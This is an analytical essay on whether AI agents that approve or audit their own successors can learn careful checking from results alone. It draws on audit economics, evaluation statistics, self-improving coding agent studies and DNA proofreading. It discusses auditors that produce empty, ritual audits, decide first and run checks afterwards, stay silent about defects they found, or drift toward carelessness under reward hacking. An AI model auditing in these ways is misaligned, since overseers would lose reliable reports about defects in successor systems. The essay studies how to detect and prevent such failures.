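# Can AI agents learn to audit their successors carefully from results alone? Outcome-only selection and process supervision compared

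## How careful auditing differs from its appearance

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks with little human help. Some can modify their own code or help to build the agents that replace them, so it matters whether they check the new versions carefully. They might learn to do so from the results of their decisions alone, or they might need feedback on each step of their checking.

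An audit consists of the checks that an agent runs on a proposed successor and the verdict to accept or reject it. (A successor is a new or modified agent that would replace, or work alongside, the agent that made or approved it.) An audit is careful if its verdict changes reliably when the successor has a defect that matters. If someone breaks something important in a sound successor and runs the audit again, the approval should turn into a rejection. An audit that approves both versions is empty, even if it includes forty tests, a long log and a page of reasoning. Language models can produce all of these easily, so an audit's length doesn't show that it was careful.

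Human auditors have provided a clear example of audits that look careful but are empty. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), found that staff at the accounting firm BF Borgers had copied workpapers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and reviews that nobody carried out, so anyone who judged the audits by the file would have seen planning, review and sign-off. More than 1,500 company filings relied on the firm's work. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

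### Two auditors with the same rejection count

Two rates make the definition measurable. Sensitivity is the share of defective successors that the auditor rejects. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound successors that it rejects. Youden's index, a measure from medical testing, is the difference between them:

J = sensitivity − false-rejection rate

The index is 1 for an auditor that rejects every defective successor and no sound one, and 0 for an auditor that rejects both kinds at the same rate. It is negative when the auditor rejects sound successors more often than defective ones, which makes its verdicts worse than random ones unless someone notices and reverses them.

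Suppose 1,000 successors come up for approval and 50 are defective. A discerning auditor rejects 60, of which 40 are defective. A random auditor also rejects 60, of which an average of 3 are defective.

| | Discerning auditor | Random auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Successors rejected | 60 | 60 |
| Defective ones among them | 40 | about 3 |
| Sensitivity | 40/50 = 0.80 | 3/50 = 0.06 |
| False-rejection rate | 20/950 = 0.02 | 57/950 = 0.06 |
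| Youden's index | 0.78 | 0 |
| Defective successors accepted | 10 | about 47 |

From outside, the careful auditor and the random auditor look the same. Both rejected 6% of the candidates, and the random auditor can attach a log of any length to each rejection by writing its reasons after it decides.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why J is the natural index. They write about language models that judge other models' outputs, but the same algebra applies here. If a share x of successors is defective, the auditor rejects a share y = sensitivity × x + false-rejection rate × (1 − x). When x rises, y rises by J times as much. If the defective share rises from 5% to 15% in a bad month, the discerning auditor's rejections rise from 6% to nearly 14%, as the definition of a careful audit requires, while the random auditor's stay at 6%.

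Plain accuracy obscures these differences when defects are rare. The discerning auditor is right 97% of the time, an auditor that approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time, and the random one about 90%. Collot and colleagues describe a real choice between two judges on a set where 8.3% of the items were violations. The stricter judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean items, while the more lenient one caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The lenient judge had higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the strict judge had a higher Youden's index, 0.61 to 0.49.

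Language models that check other models' work tend to accept most of it, good or bad, which makes their accuracy high when little of the work is bad. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge language models' feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback, so their index was below 0.25. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

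Those models are old by now, but newer ones show a similar pattern on a different task. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested how well three models, including GPT-6 Luna, could check a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs, each with one sentence that is supposed to be acceptable and one that is not. When the models picked the better sentence of each English pair, they agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five human judges did. Yet they caught only 9 to 20% of the labels that humans did not support, while a single human judge caught 47%. The English set had just 19 such labels, so these percentages are imprecise, and on a larger French set the models came much closer to a single judge (38 to 46%, against 50%). None of the three is its developer's strongest model.

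The index J implicitly weights misses against false rejections. With 50 defective successors and 950 sound ones, each extra miss lowers J by 1/50 and each extra false rejection lowers it by 1/950, so a miss counts 19 times as much. That could be far too much or far too little, depending on what the defect does, so J is a questionable guide for choosing between two decent auditors. But whatever the relative harm of the two errors, an auditor with a J of zero does no better than a weighted coin, because its verdicts carry no information about the defect.

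### What a good index can hide

If 40 of the 50 defective successors crash on start-up and the other 10 leak users' passwords, an auditor that catches every crash and no leak gets the same respectable index as the discerning auditor, 0.78. An index is always measured against a particular list of defects, so a careful audit has to cover the defects that matter, and somebody has to decide which those are.

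An agent that audits a successor built much like itself may well be worst at noticing the defects the two share. Tang and Qu examined pairs whose labels humans supported but a model validator flagged. Ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on these pairs than on the ones the validator accepted, so the validator and the tested models had trouble with the same sentences.

The checks also have to come before the decision and affect it. If an auditor decides first and then runs tests just to record them, every check will appear in the log even though none of them affected the decision.

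The auditor also has to report what it finds. In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo included reporting in her much-cited definition of audit quality, which *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance of reporting what was discovered. An auditor that discovers 90% of breaches and reports half of them scores 0.45, the same as one that discovers 45% and reports them all, but the first needs better incentives and the second needs better tests.

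DeAngelo's wording has two problems when applied to successors. "Market assessed" makes quality depend on what the buyers of audits believe, and buyers who see only the file can be wrong. The wording also leaves out false alarms, so an auditor that reported a breach at every client would count as perfect. DeAngelo expected large firms to be more honest, because a firm that covers up for one client risks losing all the others. Simunic and Stein found the link between that threat and the chance of discovering a breach very vague, and they seem right. Fear of exposure gives an auditor a reason to report what it finds, and perhaps to look harder, but doesn't make it more skilled. Simunic and Stein instead tied an auditor's credibility to the statistical power of its tests, which is the same measure as sensitivity.

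The reasons an auditor reports matter even when its verdict is correct. An auditor that finds the password leak and rejects the successor, but gives "slow performance" as its reason, still scores well. Whoever builds the next version will then improve its speed and leave the leak in place.

Working auditors often equate quality with compliance. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) cites a survey in which audit professionals took compliance with auditing standards as the sign of a good audit, while individual investors valued competence. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is still little agreement on a definition. Compliance is the easiest version to fake, at least where inspectors judge it from the audit file, and BF Borgers faked it on a large scale.

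*The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) turned this worry into a general thesis. Since the early 1980s, auditing had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argued that much of it worked as ritual. Organisations make themselves auditable, auditors confirm that the right procedures exist, and everyone is reassured whether or not anybody has examined the work itself. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power recounts two objections to the book. Critics said it drew its cases from places where the ritual had already set in, and that it didn't explain the mechanism that keeps such rituals going. The book is therefore good evidence that verification can become ritual, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

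### Four hard cases

An auditor that approves everything has a perfect record if all 20 successors it audits happen to be sound, which occurs about 36% of the time at a 5% defect rate. A careful auditor with the discerning auditor's error rates would probably match that record, but has about a one-in-three chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of the 20. Sensitivity is undefined here because there are no defective successors to divide by. The lucky auditor's audits are still empty, since the definition concerns what the verdict would have been if a defect had been there, which no amount of data about those 20 successors can show.

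Skipping a check can be part of a careful audit. Yim (2010), in *Fraud Detection and Financial Reporting and Audit Delay*, models an auditor who sees a red flag and must decide whether to extend the audit. In equilibrium, the auditor extends the audit less often when fraud is less likely to begin with or when the audit procedures are more reliable.

The same thing happens with successors. Suppose one has passed a test that catches 95% of defects and wrongly fails 2% of sound successors. Its chance of being defective falls from 5% to under 0.3%. Among 1,000 such successors, a further check with the discerning auditor's error rates would catch about 2 defective ones and reject about 21 sound ones, if its mistakes are independent of the earlier test's. Unless a miss is roughly ten times as bad as a false rejection, the auditor is right to skip the check. Its log will then have the same gap as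 the log of a lazy auditor that skips the check for no reason.

The auditor that decides first and checks afterwards is harder to classify. If its snap decision picks up nothing relevant, its index is near zero. But if it can reject 60% of the defective successors and only 5% of the sound ones at a glance, its index is 0.55, which is better than many auditors achieve by working through a checklist. Its verdict then depends on the defect, even though its checks contribute nothing. Someone who only wants fewer defective successors could reasonably accept this.

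An auditor that decides at a glance and runs its checks afterwards works well while successors resemble the ones it was trained on. Until that changes, anyone reading the log will wrongly credit the checks with the protection. Once successors differ, the glance fails, and the checks that might have caught the new defects finish too late to affect the verdict. Process supervision, which means rewarding or correcting an agent's steps instead of only its result, would here reward checks that have no effect on the verdict. The definition of careful auditing should therefore require that the results of checks arrive before the verdict, though this is the condition most open to dispute.

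The last kind of auditor does everything right until the final step, when it stays silent about a defect it has found. The index counts its approval as a miss, the same as if it had found nothing. Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how hard it is to tell whether an auditor failed to find a problem or chose not to report it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' pollution readings with readings that independent technical teams took at the same places soon afterwards. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of the plants were over the legal limit for airborne particles. The independent teams found 59% over it. Even if every plant the auditors named was in violation, they reported fewer than one violation in eight.

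Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that Duflo and colleagues estimated cost about 40,000 to do in full. This suggests that auditors never took some of the readings, so what looks like silence may partly be a lack of findings to report.

Inability probably doesn't explain the auditors' false reports. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool, had independent teams recheck a fifth of their readings and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much the rechecks would have achieved alone.

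### Which observations tell the cases apart

Logs do little to distinguish careful auditing from its appearance. If someone other than the auditor keeps the timestamps, a log can show that the checks ran before the verdict was recorded, but not that the verdict depended on them. A rejection count from a single point in time is no more informative. Counts over time are more useful because a careful auditor's count rises when defects become more common, but using them this way requires independent evidence that defects have increased.

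Results from accepted successors provide evidence of an auditor's care, but it accumulates slowly. Of the 940 successors that each auditor in the example accepts, about 1% are defective for the discerning auditor and 5% for the random one. In a sample of 20 accepted successors from each, the chance of finding no defects is about 81% for the discerning auditor and 35% for the random one, so a clean run of 20 is weak evidence of care. Rejected successors provide much stronger evidence. In a sample of ten rejected successors from each, six or seven of the discerning auditor's should turn out to be defective, and most likely none of the random auditor's. But rejected successors normally never go into use, so this evidence is missing under outcome-only selection, which keeps or reinforces agents solely according to measured downstream results, unless someone deliberately runs the rejects.

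Restatements, in which a company later corrects accounts that an auditor had passed, are financial auditing's rough counterpart to results from use. Rajgopal and colleagues tested 14 common proxies for audit quality against audit failures alleged by regulators and in lawsuits. With all 14 in one regression, restatements predicted each of the six most cited kinds of failure. Results that arrive late can evidently provide some information about how an audit went. However, the parties settled nearly all of these cases, and a restatement may itself prompt legal action.

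For the remaining distinctions someone has to change one thing and watch the verdict. A planted defect, put into a successor on purpose, exposes the lucky auditor. Withdrawing the earlier test result separates justified skipping from laziness, since the careful auditor will now run the check. To catch an auditor that decides first, swap a passing check result for a failing one, leave the successor alone, and see whether the approval survives. (Researchers make similar changes to the written reasoning of language models, which can set out its steps in perfect order after the answer is in effect settled.)

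None of these works well when an auditor reports nothing, because it approves whether it hid a planted defect or overlooked it. Changing the auditor's incentives to report can help, as it did in Gujarat, but reports may become more truthful because the auditor looks harder as well as because it discloses more of what it finds. A private record of what the auditor found would show whether it had noticed the defect, provided that the auditor kept one and didn't write it for others to read.

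## The argument that selection on results can produce careful auditing

The attraction of outcome-only selection is that nobody has to know what a good audit looks like. If agents that audit carefully end up with better successors, then keeping the agents with the best results also keeps the careful ones, whatever their methods. Farmers raised milk yields this way long before anyone understood lactation. For the same thing to work with auditing, six premises have to hold:

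1. Careful audits change results.
2. The measure registers the change before selection takes place.
3. The difference is large enough to stand out from the noise.
4. The credit reaches the auditor.
5. No cheaper route leads to the same score.
6. The habit that selection favours also works on new kinds of successor.

The first five conditions would make careful auditors spread as long as successors stay much the same, and the sixth is needed once successors change. All six are matters of degree, and simple arithmetic shows how demanding they are.

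### What a careful audit is worth

Careful checking can change results. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated a program that repeatedly revises one of its own settings, the number of slices into which it divides a curve to estimate the area underneath. They scored it by the share of 36 problems that it solved accurately enough. One version adopted any revision that did better on eight randomly drawn problems, and in 76.5% of its runs it adopted at least one revision that made it worse. A second version first tested each promising revision on up to 1,024 further draws, and it adopted no harmful revisions in 2,000 runs. It finished with 77.7% of the problems solved, compared with 75.8% for the first version, but used about nine times as many evaluations.

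The same experiment also supports the objection that careful checking helps only when a quick check would miss mistakes. When Wu and colleagues demanded more accurate answers, the quick version made no mistakes, so the extra testing tripled the resources used with no benefit.

A small model makes this precise. Suppose that a missed defect lowers a successor's score by 20 percentage points. A careful auditor misses 20% of defects, like the discerning auditor described earlier, and each of its audits uses up time and computing worth 0.3 points. An empty auditor misses 94%, like the random one, and spends 0.05 points. If a share p of successors is defective, the expected losses per audit are:

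careful: 0.20 × 20 × p + 0.3 = 4p + 0.3

empty: 0.94 × 20 × p + 0.05 = 18.8p + 0.05

When 5% of successors are defective, the careful auditor loses 0.50 points per audit and the empty one loses 0.99. Their losses are equal when 14.8p = 0.25, or when the defect share p is about 1.7%. Below that, the empty audit gives better results and selection will favour it. The numbers are invented, but any model of this kind has a crossover, because being careful takes some points off every audit and saves points only when there is a defect to catch.

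In this model, an auditor that rejects everything without looking still does best of the three, because it never misses a defect and so loses only 0.05 points per audit. Fixing this requires a penalty for rejecting sound successors, say 5 points each for the lost improvement. The auditor that rejects everything then loses 4.8 points per audit. Given how often the discerning and random auditors reject sound successors, the penalty also widens the discerning auditor's lead over the random one from 0.49 to about 0.68 points and lowers the crossover to about 0.4%.

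Against an auditor that approves everything, the new penalty for rejecting sound successors counts against the careful auditor, because the other auditor never rejects one. The careful auditor's lead is then 0.45 points, and the crossover is about 2.2%. If the careful auditor wrongly rejected more than about 12% of sound successors, it would do worse than approving everything. An advantage of selecting on results is that it penalises excessive suspicion as well as negligence, without anyone having to decide the right balance in advance.

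### Harm that arrives late or off the scale

Some defects show up at once. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own code. The system first tests each new version on ten coding tasks and discards any that can no longer edit code. An auditor that approved such a version would get a bad result almost immediately.

Other defects take longer to cause harm. At a 5% defect share, the careful audit prevents 0.74 points of harm, but the audit itself uses an extra 0.25 points. Selection therefore favors it over the empty audit only if at least 34% of the harm appears before selection. A successor that leaks passwords may never do worse on a coding test. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, self-improvement could amplify the resulting faults from one generation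 to the next.

Scores also understate the worst defects. Suppose that one successor in 1,000 has a defect that does 1,000 points' worth of damage. If all the damage counts, the careful audit again comes out ahead, by 0.49 points. But a score that runs from 0 to 100 can fall by at most 100 points, and if the damage is capped at 100, the empty audit comes out ahead by about 0.18 points. Selection would then remove careful auditors even though their audits are better when all the damage is counted.

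*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) reports a similar case in robotics. An agent kept crashing even after hundreds of millions of training steps, so the researchers restarted some of its training episodes from situations that had ended badly. The agent learned to navigate more cautiously, but its average reward didn't improve, so selecting agents on that average could not have favoured the caution.

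### How many successors it takes

Even a real difference has to stand out from chance variation. The standard formula for the number of successors needed in each of two groups is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the difference between the groups and σ is the standard deviation, the typical distance of one successor's score from the average. The value 1.96 sets the chance of seeing a difference where there is none at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80%. With a standard deviation of 7 points, detecting a difference of 0.49 points takes about 3,200 successors per group.

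| Share of successors that are defective | Lead of the careful audit, in points | Successors needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | about 510 |
| 5% | 0.49 | about 3,200 |
| 3% | 0.19 | about 20,000 |
| 2% | 0.05 | about 360,000 |
| 1% | −0.10 | the empty audit wins |

Seven points is a realistic amount of noise. If an agent that can solve half of all tasks attempts 50 of them, its score has a standard error of 7 points, and Zhang and colleagues scored most of their agents on 60 tasks or fewer. One of their runs produced 80 new agents and took about two weeks. At that rate, two groups of 3,200 successors would need 80 runs, which would take about three years one after another. Giving each successor 200 tasks would cut the number of successors to about 800 per group, but each group would still need around 160,000 task attempts.

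*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a similar formula for tests of language models. In its worked example, drawing ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%, which is still about 15 times the lead discussed here. Larger tests help, but a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand items, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons.

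Experiments with self-improving agents have the same problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) compared ways of choosing which version of a coding agent to develop further. With the older model GPT-4o, the paper's method beat an established one by 1.9 points over twelve runs of each, with 8,496 evaluations per run. The 95% interval ran from −0.9 to 4.7, so a lead about four times as large as 0.49 could still have been chance. Wu and colleagues saw a gain closer to 0.49 when they trained an image classifier. The best of three candidates scored 0.43 points higher than its parent on 13,769 images, but 0.02 points lower on 25,000 fresh draws.

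An advocate of selection can fairly reply that 3,200 is a standard for proof, and that selection can work without proof. If two auditors each approve 80 successors and the one with the better average survives, the careful auditor survives about 67% of the time. This bias adds up over many rounds, but it has to outpace the random edits that damage careful habits. It is also much smaller if each auditor approves only one successor, in which case the careful auditor survives just 52% of the time.

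The signal gets even weaker when the same expected harm comes from rarer, worse defects. So far, the 7 points have represented all the variation in scores, but missed defects add more. With that included, the original case, where 5% of successors are defective and each miss loses 20 points, needs about 3,900 successors per group. If 1% are defective and each miss loses 100 points, it needs about 6,900. If 0.1% are defective and each miss loses 1,000 points, on a scale with no cap, it needs about 40,000. Care raises the average score by 0.49 points in all three cases, but most groups of 20 successors would contain no defects in the second case, and nearly all would contain none in the third.

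People most want a careful auditor for rare, severe and delayed defects, but results provide the least information about them. Testing averages more rigorously won't solve this problem. Wu and colleagues can limit the chance of ever adopting a change that fails to improve the average, but they note that this does not bound catastrophic losses.

### Whether the credit reaches the auditor

When an auditor misses a defect, its successor's score falls, but selection has to act on the auditor. The natural solution is to judge an agent by its whole lineage, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the scores used by two earlier systems correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the best results among an agent's descendants, while results pooled over the lineage correlated at 0.63 to 0.78.

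But a lineage's results also depend on its members' coding skill, the model they run on and luck. If these factors dilute the careful auditor's lead, the number of successors needed rises with the square of the dilution. For example, if only a third of the lead appears in the result that decides the auditor's survival, the number needed rises from 3,200 to 28,800.

Selecting agents for coding skill can also make their auditing more careless. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which a coding agent evolves together with the reviewer that grades its work. In one run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared. An edit that makes the coder much better and the reviewer slightly worse would look like an improvement to anyone who saw only the coder's results.

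Iacob and colleagues avoided this by scoring the reviewers separately, on code changes whose correct verdicts were already known. A new reviewer replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The resulting coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, against 75.0% for one from a search without an evolving reviewer. This is encouraging evidence that better checking leads to better results. But it provides little evidence about whether selection on the coder's results would reward a good auditor, because the search selected reviewers using the known verdicts instead.

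### Cheaper routes to the same score

Some ways to score well without auditing carefully are easy to block. Penalizing wrongful rejections stops auditors from rejecting everything, and sealed tests, whose contents and scores the agent can't see or change, make tampering harder. But an honest agent can still neglect its audits if something else raises its score faster.

Economists have a well-developed theory of this problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for a measured task discourages attention to the others, because every hour spent on them forfeits pay. The paper's main example is paying teachers by test scores. Teachers may work harder, but critics expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

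Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that it is sometimes best to offer no bonus. They consider a building contractor whose punctuality the client can measure and whose attention to detail the client can't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, a fixed wage is better than any bonus for punctuality, because the bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into being punctual. The proof assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The equivalent of that work for an AI agent would be care that it already has from earlier training. If an agent has such care, strong selection on a coding score could destroy careful habits that weaker selection would have left alone.

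The theory describes people who understand how their pay works and respond to it, but selection does not require that understanding. Among agents that both write code and audit, those that happen to spend more of their computing budget on code will score higher, and the system will copy them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the idea to AI early on. They pointed out that a designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without a crash, but will struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, express the idea as a formula. If a quality is really worth w and the measure rewards it at a rate r, the agent values it at λr + (1 − λ)w, where λ is how much the measure drives the agent's behaviour. If the measure leaves a quality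 out, r is 0 and the agent values that quality at only (1 − λ)w.

The effect can be large. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but the measure covers only one of them, with r = w = 1 and λ = 0.8. The agent then treats the measured quality as worth 1 and the other as worth 0.2. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent's best split of effort is proportional to the squares of these weights. The unmeasured quality gets about 4% of the effort, when it should get half.

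Whether this applies to auditors depends on how much the final results cover. A score that captured everything of value in a successor would reward coding and auditing in the right proportions. Wang and Huang disagree, arguing that a single overall score gives the agent only one number and leaves most qualities uncontrolled. An agent does learn slowly from one number, but their argument seems mistaken about incentives, since a score that tracked total value would fall whenever the agent neglected any part of it. However, no coding benchmark is such a score. Wang and Huang do accept that agents neglect an unmeasured quality less when effort on a measured one also improves it, as when an auditor looking for crashes comes across the password leak.

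Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer two remedies that carry over to auditors. One is to put the tasks that are hard to measure into a separate job, since an agent that only audits can't gain by spending its budget on code. The other is to reduce the burden of the neglected task instead of increasing the reward for it. If the checks are funded separately, so that a careful audit uses no more of the auditor's budget than an empty one, the careful auditor leads by 0.74 points at a 5% defect share and the crossover disappears. Detecting the lead then takes about 1,400 successors per group instead of 3,200. Separating the jobs has limits, though, because an auditor can still run many shallow checks in place of a few deep ones, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that a worker on piece rates may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed.

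### Successors of a new kind

Selection on results has produced improvements that carry over to new conditions. Zhang and colleagues evolved agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On a different benchmark in several programming languages, the best evolved agent scored 28.9% and the original agent 14.2%. When they replaced the underlying language model with a newer one, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the original 19.0%.

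These gains are in coding, and it's less clear that gains in auditing would carry over as well. Better file-editing tools help with almost any program, but an auditor that catches every crash can still miss every password leak, as in the earlier example.

New kinds of defect may also appear faster than selection can respond. Wang and Huang note that the number of possible interactions between tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, so ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Only some pairs will interact in ways that matter, but a successor with twice as many tools could still have about four times as many places for a new fault. A fault must cause harm before selection can favour auditors that catch it.

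### When a careful lineage runs out of defects

If all six premises hold at first and careful auditors spread, defects should become rarer. Zhang and colleagues found that when their system kept only its latest agent, one poor self-modification made later improvements harder to achieve. A lineage that keeps such agents out should have better builders and therefore fewer defective proposals. As its defect share falls from 5% to 2%, the number of successors needed to detect the value of care rises from 3,200 to about 360,000. Below 1.7%, selection starts to favour empty audits. Care would then decline until defects became common again, so the lineage might settle near the crossover or swing around it. That is acceptable if a missed defect really does 20 points of harm, but dangerous if it does much more.

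A similar problem is well documented in reinforcement learning. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes it in neural networks that learn games by trial and error. Once a network has learned to avoid a disaster, disasters disappear from its recent experience, so it forgets what leads to them and makes the same mistake again. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders and colleagues, 2017), an agent had mastered the video game Pong, but its probability of taking a disastrous action kept varying between one in a billion and 30% as training continued. In a related test, the rate of disasters fell only when the researchers stopped the agent from learning.

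An agent whose model is frozen won't forget in this way, but it can still lose a check when someone edits its code. Removing a check that hasn't caught anything for months saves computation on every audit, and the results will look slightly better until the next defect appears.

The best reply is that defects can be introduced deliberately. If half of all successors were defective, careful auditors would outscore careless ones by 7.15 points, and about 36 successors per group would be enough to detect the difference, even with the variation that the defects add. Raising the penalty for a miss helps less. With 5% of successors defective, a penalty of 100 points would still require about 430 successors per group, and no penalty could reduce that number much below 310, because most successors would have no defect to miss. Lipton and colleagues also found large penalties ineffective, because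 a network stops learning from a disaster once the examples have dropped out of its memory. Their remedy was to train a second network to predict danger, with dangerous situations always making up half of its training examples.

Iacob and colleagues raise the frequency of hard cases in another way. When a new reviewer of scientific papers replaces an old one, the researchers collect the AI-written papers that the old one accepted and reward later reviewers for rejecting them. This corrected a tendency to go easy on AI-written papers. It could also teach reviewers to reject good work, since some of the collected papers may have deserved acceptance.

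Artificially common defects have a similar side effect. If a miss loses 20 points and a wrongful rejection loses 5, an auditor should reject whenever the chance of a defect is above 20%. Suppose a warning sign appears in 30% of defective successors and 10% of sound ones. If half of all successors are defective, a successor with the sign has a 75% chance of being defective, and the auditor should reject it. At the natural defect rate of 5%, that chance is about 14%, and the auditor should approve. An auditor selected at the 50% rate would be too suspicious at the 5% rate, unless whoever runs the selection weights the scores to match the natural rate.

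Planting defects to make them common also changes the kind of selection. Whoever plants a defect already knows the right verdict, so they can score the auditor on it without waiting to see how the successor performs.

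## Selection for traits that pay off only in descendants

Selection on offspring has produced careful checking at least once, in the copying of DNA. Before a cell divides, enzymes called polymerases copy its DNA letter by letter. Many of them compare each new letter with the original strand and cut it out if it doesn't match, and other enzymes repair some of the errors that remain. In humans, only about one letter in 80 million changes between parent and child.

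DNA proofreading evolved even though most of its benefits go to descendants. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* (2021) describes this as second-order selection. A gene that makes copying more accurate spreads because the descendants that inherit it also inherit fewer harmful mutations. An agent's auditing habits are similar, since they affect results only through the successors it approves.

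### Why proofreading stops improving

In 1937, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection hadn't reduced the mutation rate to zero. One reason may be that copying DNA accurately takes energy and time. But Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate*, argue that the ultimate limit is chance. A gene variant can spread or die out by chance alone, which biologists call genetic drift, and this effect is stronger in small populations. Selection can't preserve a further gain in accuracy that is too small to outweigh drift. Lynch (2012), in *The Population-genetic Environment*, puts this "drift barrier" at an advantage of 1/(2Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed.

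Suppose each offspring carries one new harmful mutation on average, and each mutation reduces reproduction by 1%. Halving the mutation rate is then worth 0.5%, halving it again is worth 0.25%, and so on. In a population of 10,000 the barrier is 0.005%, so selection can favour the first seven halvings but not the eighth. In a population of a million it can favour 14. The larger population ends up with a mutation rate about a hundred times lower, although the enzymes and the harm per mutation are the same in both.

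These figures count only one generation's harm. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, that is about right for species that reproduce sexually, because reshuffling chromosomes soon separates a gene from most of the mutations it caused. Bacteria copy their DNA whole, so a gene that makes copying less accurate stays with the mutations it causes. Agents that copy their predecessor's code are more like bacteria, unless they also take tools from other lineages.

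The evidence for the barrier is good across very different species but weaker among similar ones. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) found lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations and in those with more protein-coding DNA, where errors have more chances to do harm. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026) notes that rates differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between single-celled organisms with huge populations and vertebrates, but that it's unclear whether the theory explains differences among mammals. The yeast study disputes the theory, reporting mutation rates far above the barrier in every species it examined.

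Whatever sets the exact limit, further gains in accuracy become worth less, much as checking does for a careful lineage that runs out of defects to find. The biology also suggests two ways agents might lose good checks. Lynch and colleagues use the drift barrier to explain why cells keep some error-prone polymerases. A polymerase that copies little DNA causes few mutations in total, so selection does little to improve it. A check that an agent rarely runs could deteriorate for the same reason. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022) adds that selection acts on the total error rate, so when one layer of repair improves, selection on the others weakens. Similarly, an agent may lose its own checks if someone else's tests already catch most defects.

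Carelessness can even spread for a while. As the University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution* explains, a bacterium with a high mutation rate may be the first to acquire a rare beneficial mutation, and the high rate then spreads along with it. A careless auditor that approves an excellent successor by chance could spread the same way. Selection sometimes corrects this later. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension* followed an *E. coli* population whose mutation rate had risen about 150-fold. Two lineages with rates 40 to 60% lower invaded the population once there was less left to gain from new mutations.

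### Where the comparison with auditing fails

A proofreading enzyme compares a copy with the original, and any difference is an error. An auditor has no such original to compare against, because a successor is supposed to differ from its predecessor. An auditor that rejected every successor would stop improvement, much as perfect proofreading would stop evolution.

Biological fitness is also a more complete measure than a test score. A fatal mutation always counts against the organism that carries it, whereas a coding benchmark may miss a leaked password. A cell also can't gain anything by appearing to have proofread its DNA, so proofreading has no counterpart to the empty audit.

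DNA proofreading in bacteria shows that selection on offspring can produce reliable checking, but it evolved under unusually favourable conditions. Bacteria reproduce in enormous numbers over thousands of generations, while a search over coding agents may produce fewer than a hundred agents.

### When the benefit arrives too late

Mutations mostly do harm straight away, but a population without them can't adapt. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested whether selection would find the mutation rate that works best in the long run. The experiments used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each experiment started with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions and lasted about 15,000 generations. Programs that evolved the ability to perform logic operations ran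 faster, and so reproduced faster.

The researchers first tested 15 fixed mutation rates, with 50 runs of each. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. They then let each program pass on its own mutation rate, which could itself change. Whether these rates started above or below the best fixed rate, they ended far below it. Fitness was measured on a scale where each point is a tenfold difference. Average fitness reached 14.45 at the best fixed rate, but only 4.61 in populations that started with a high changeable rate and 1.23 in those that started with a low one.

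To find out why, Clune and colleagues competed programs with the best long-run mutation rate against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. In all 50 runs, the unchanging programs drove the others to extinction in fewer than 40 generations, even though they could no longer improve.

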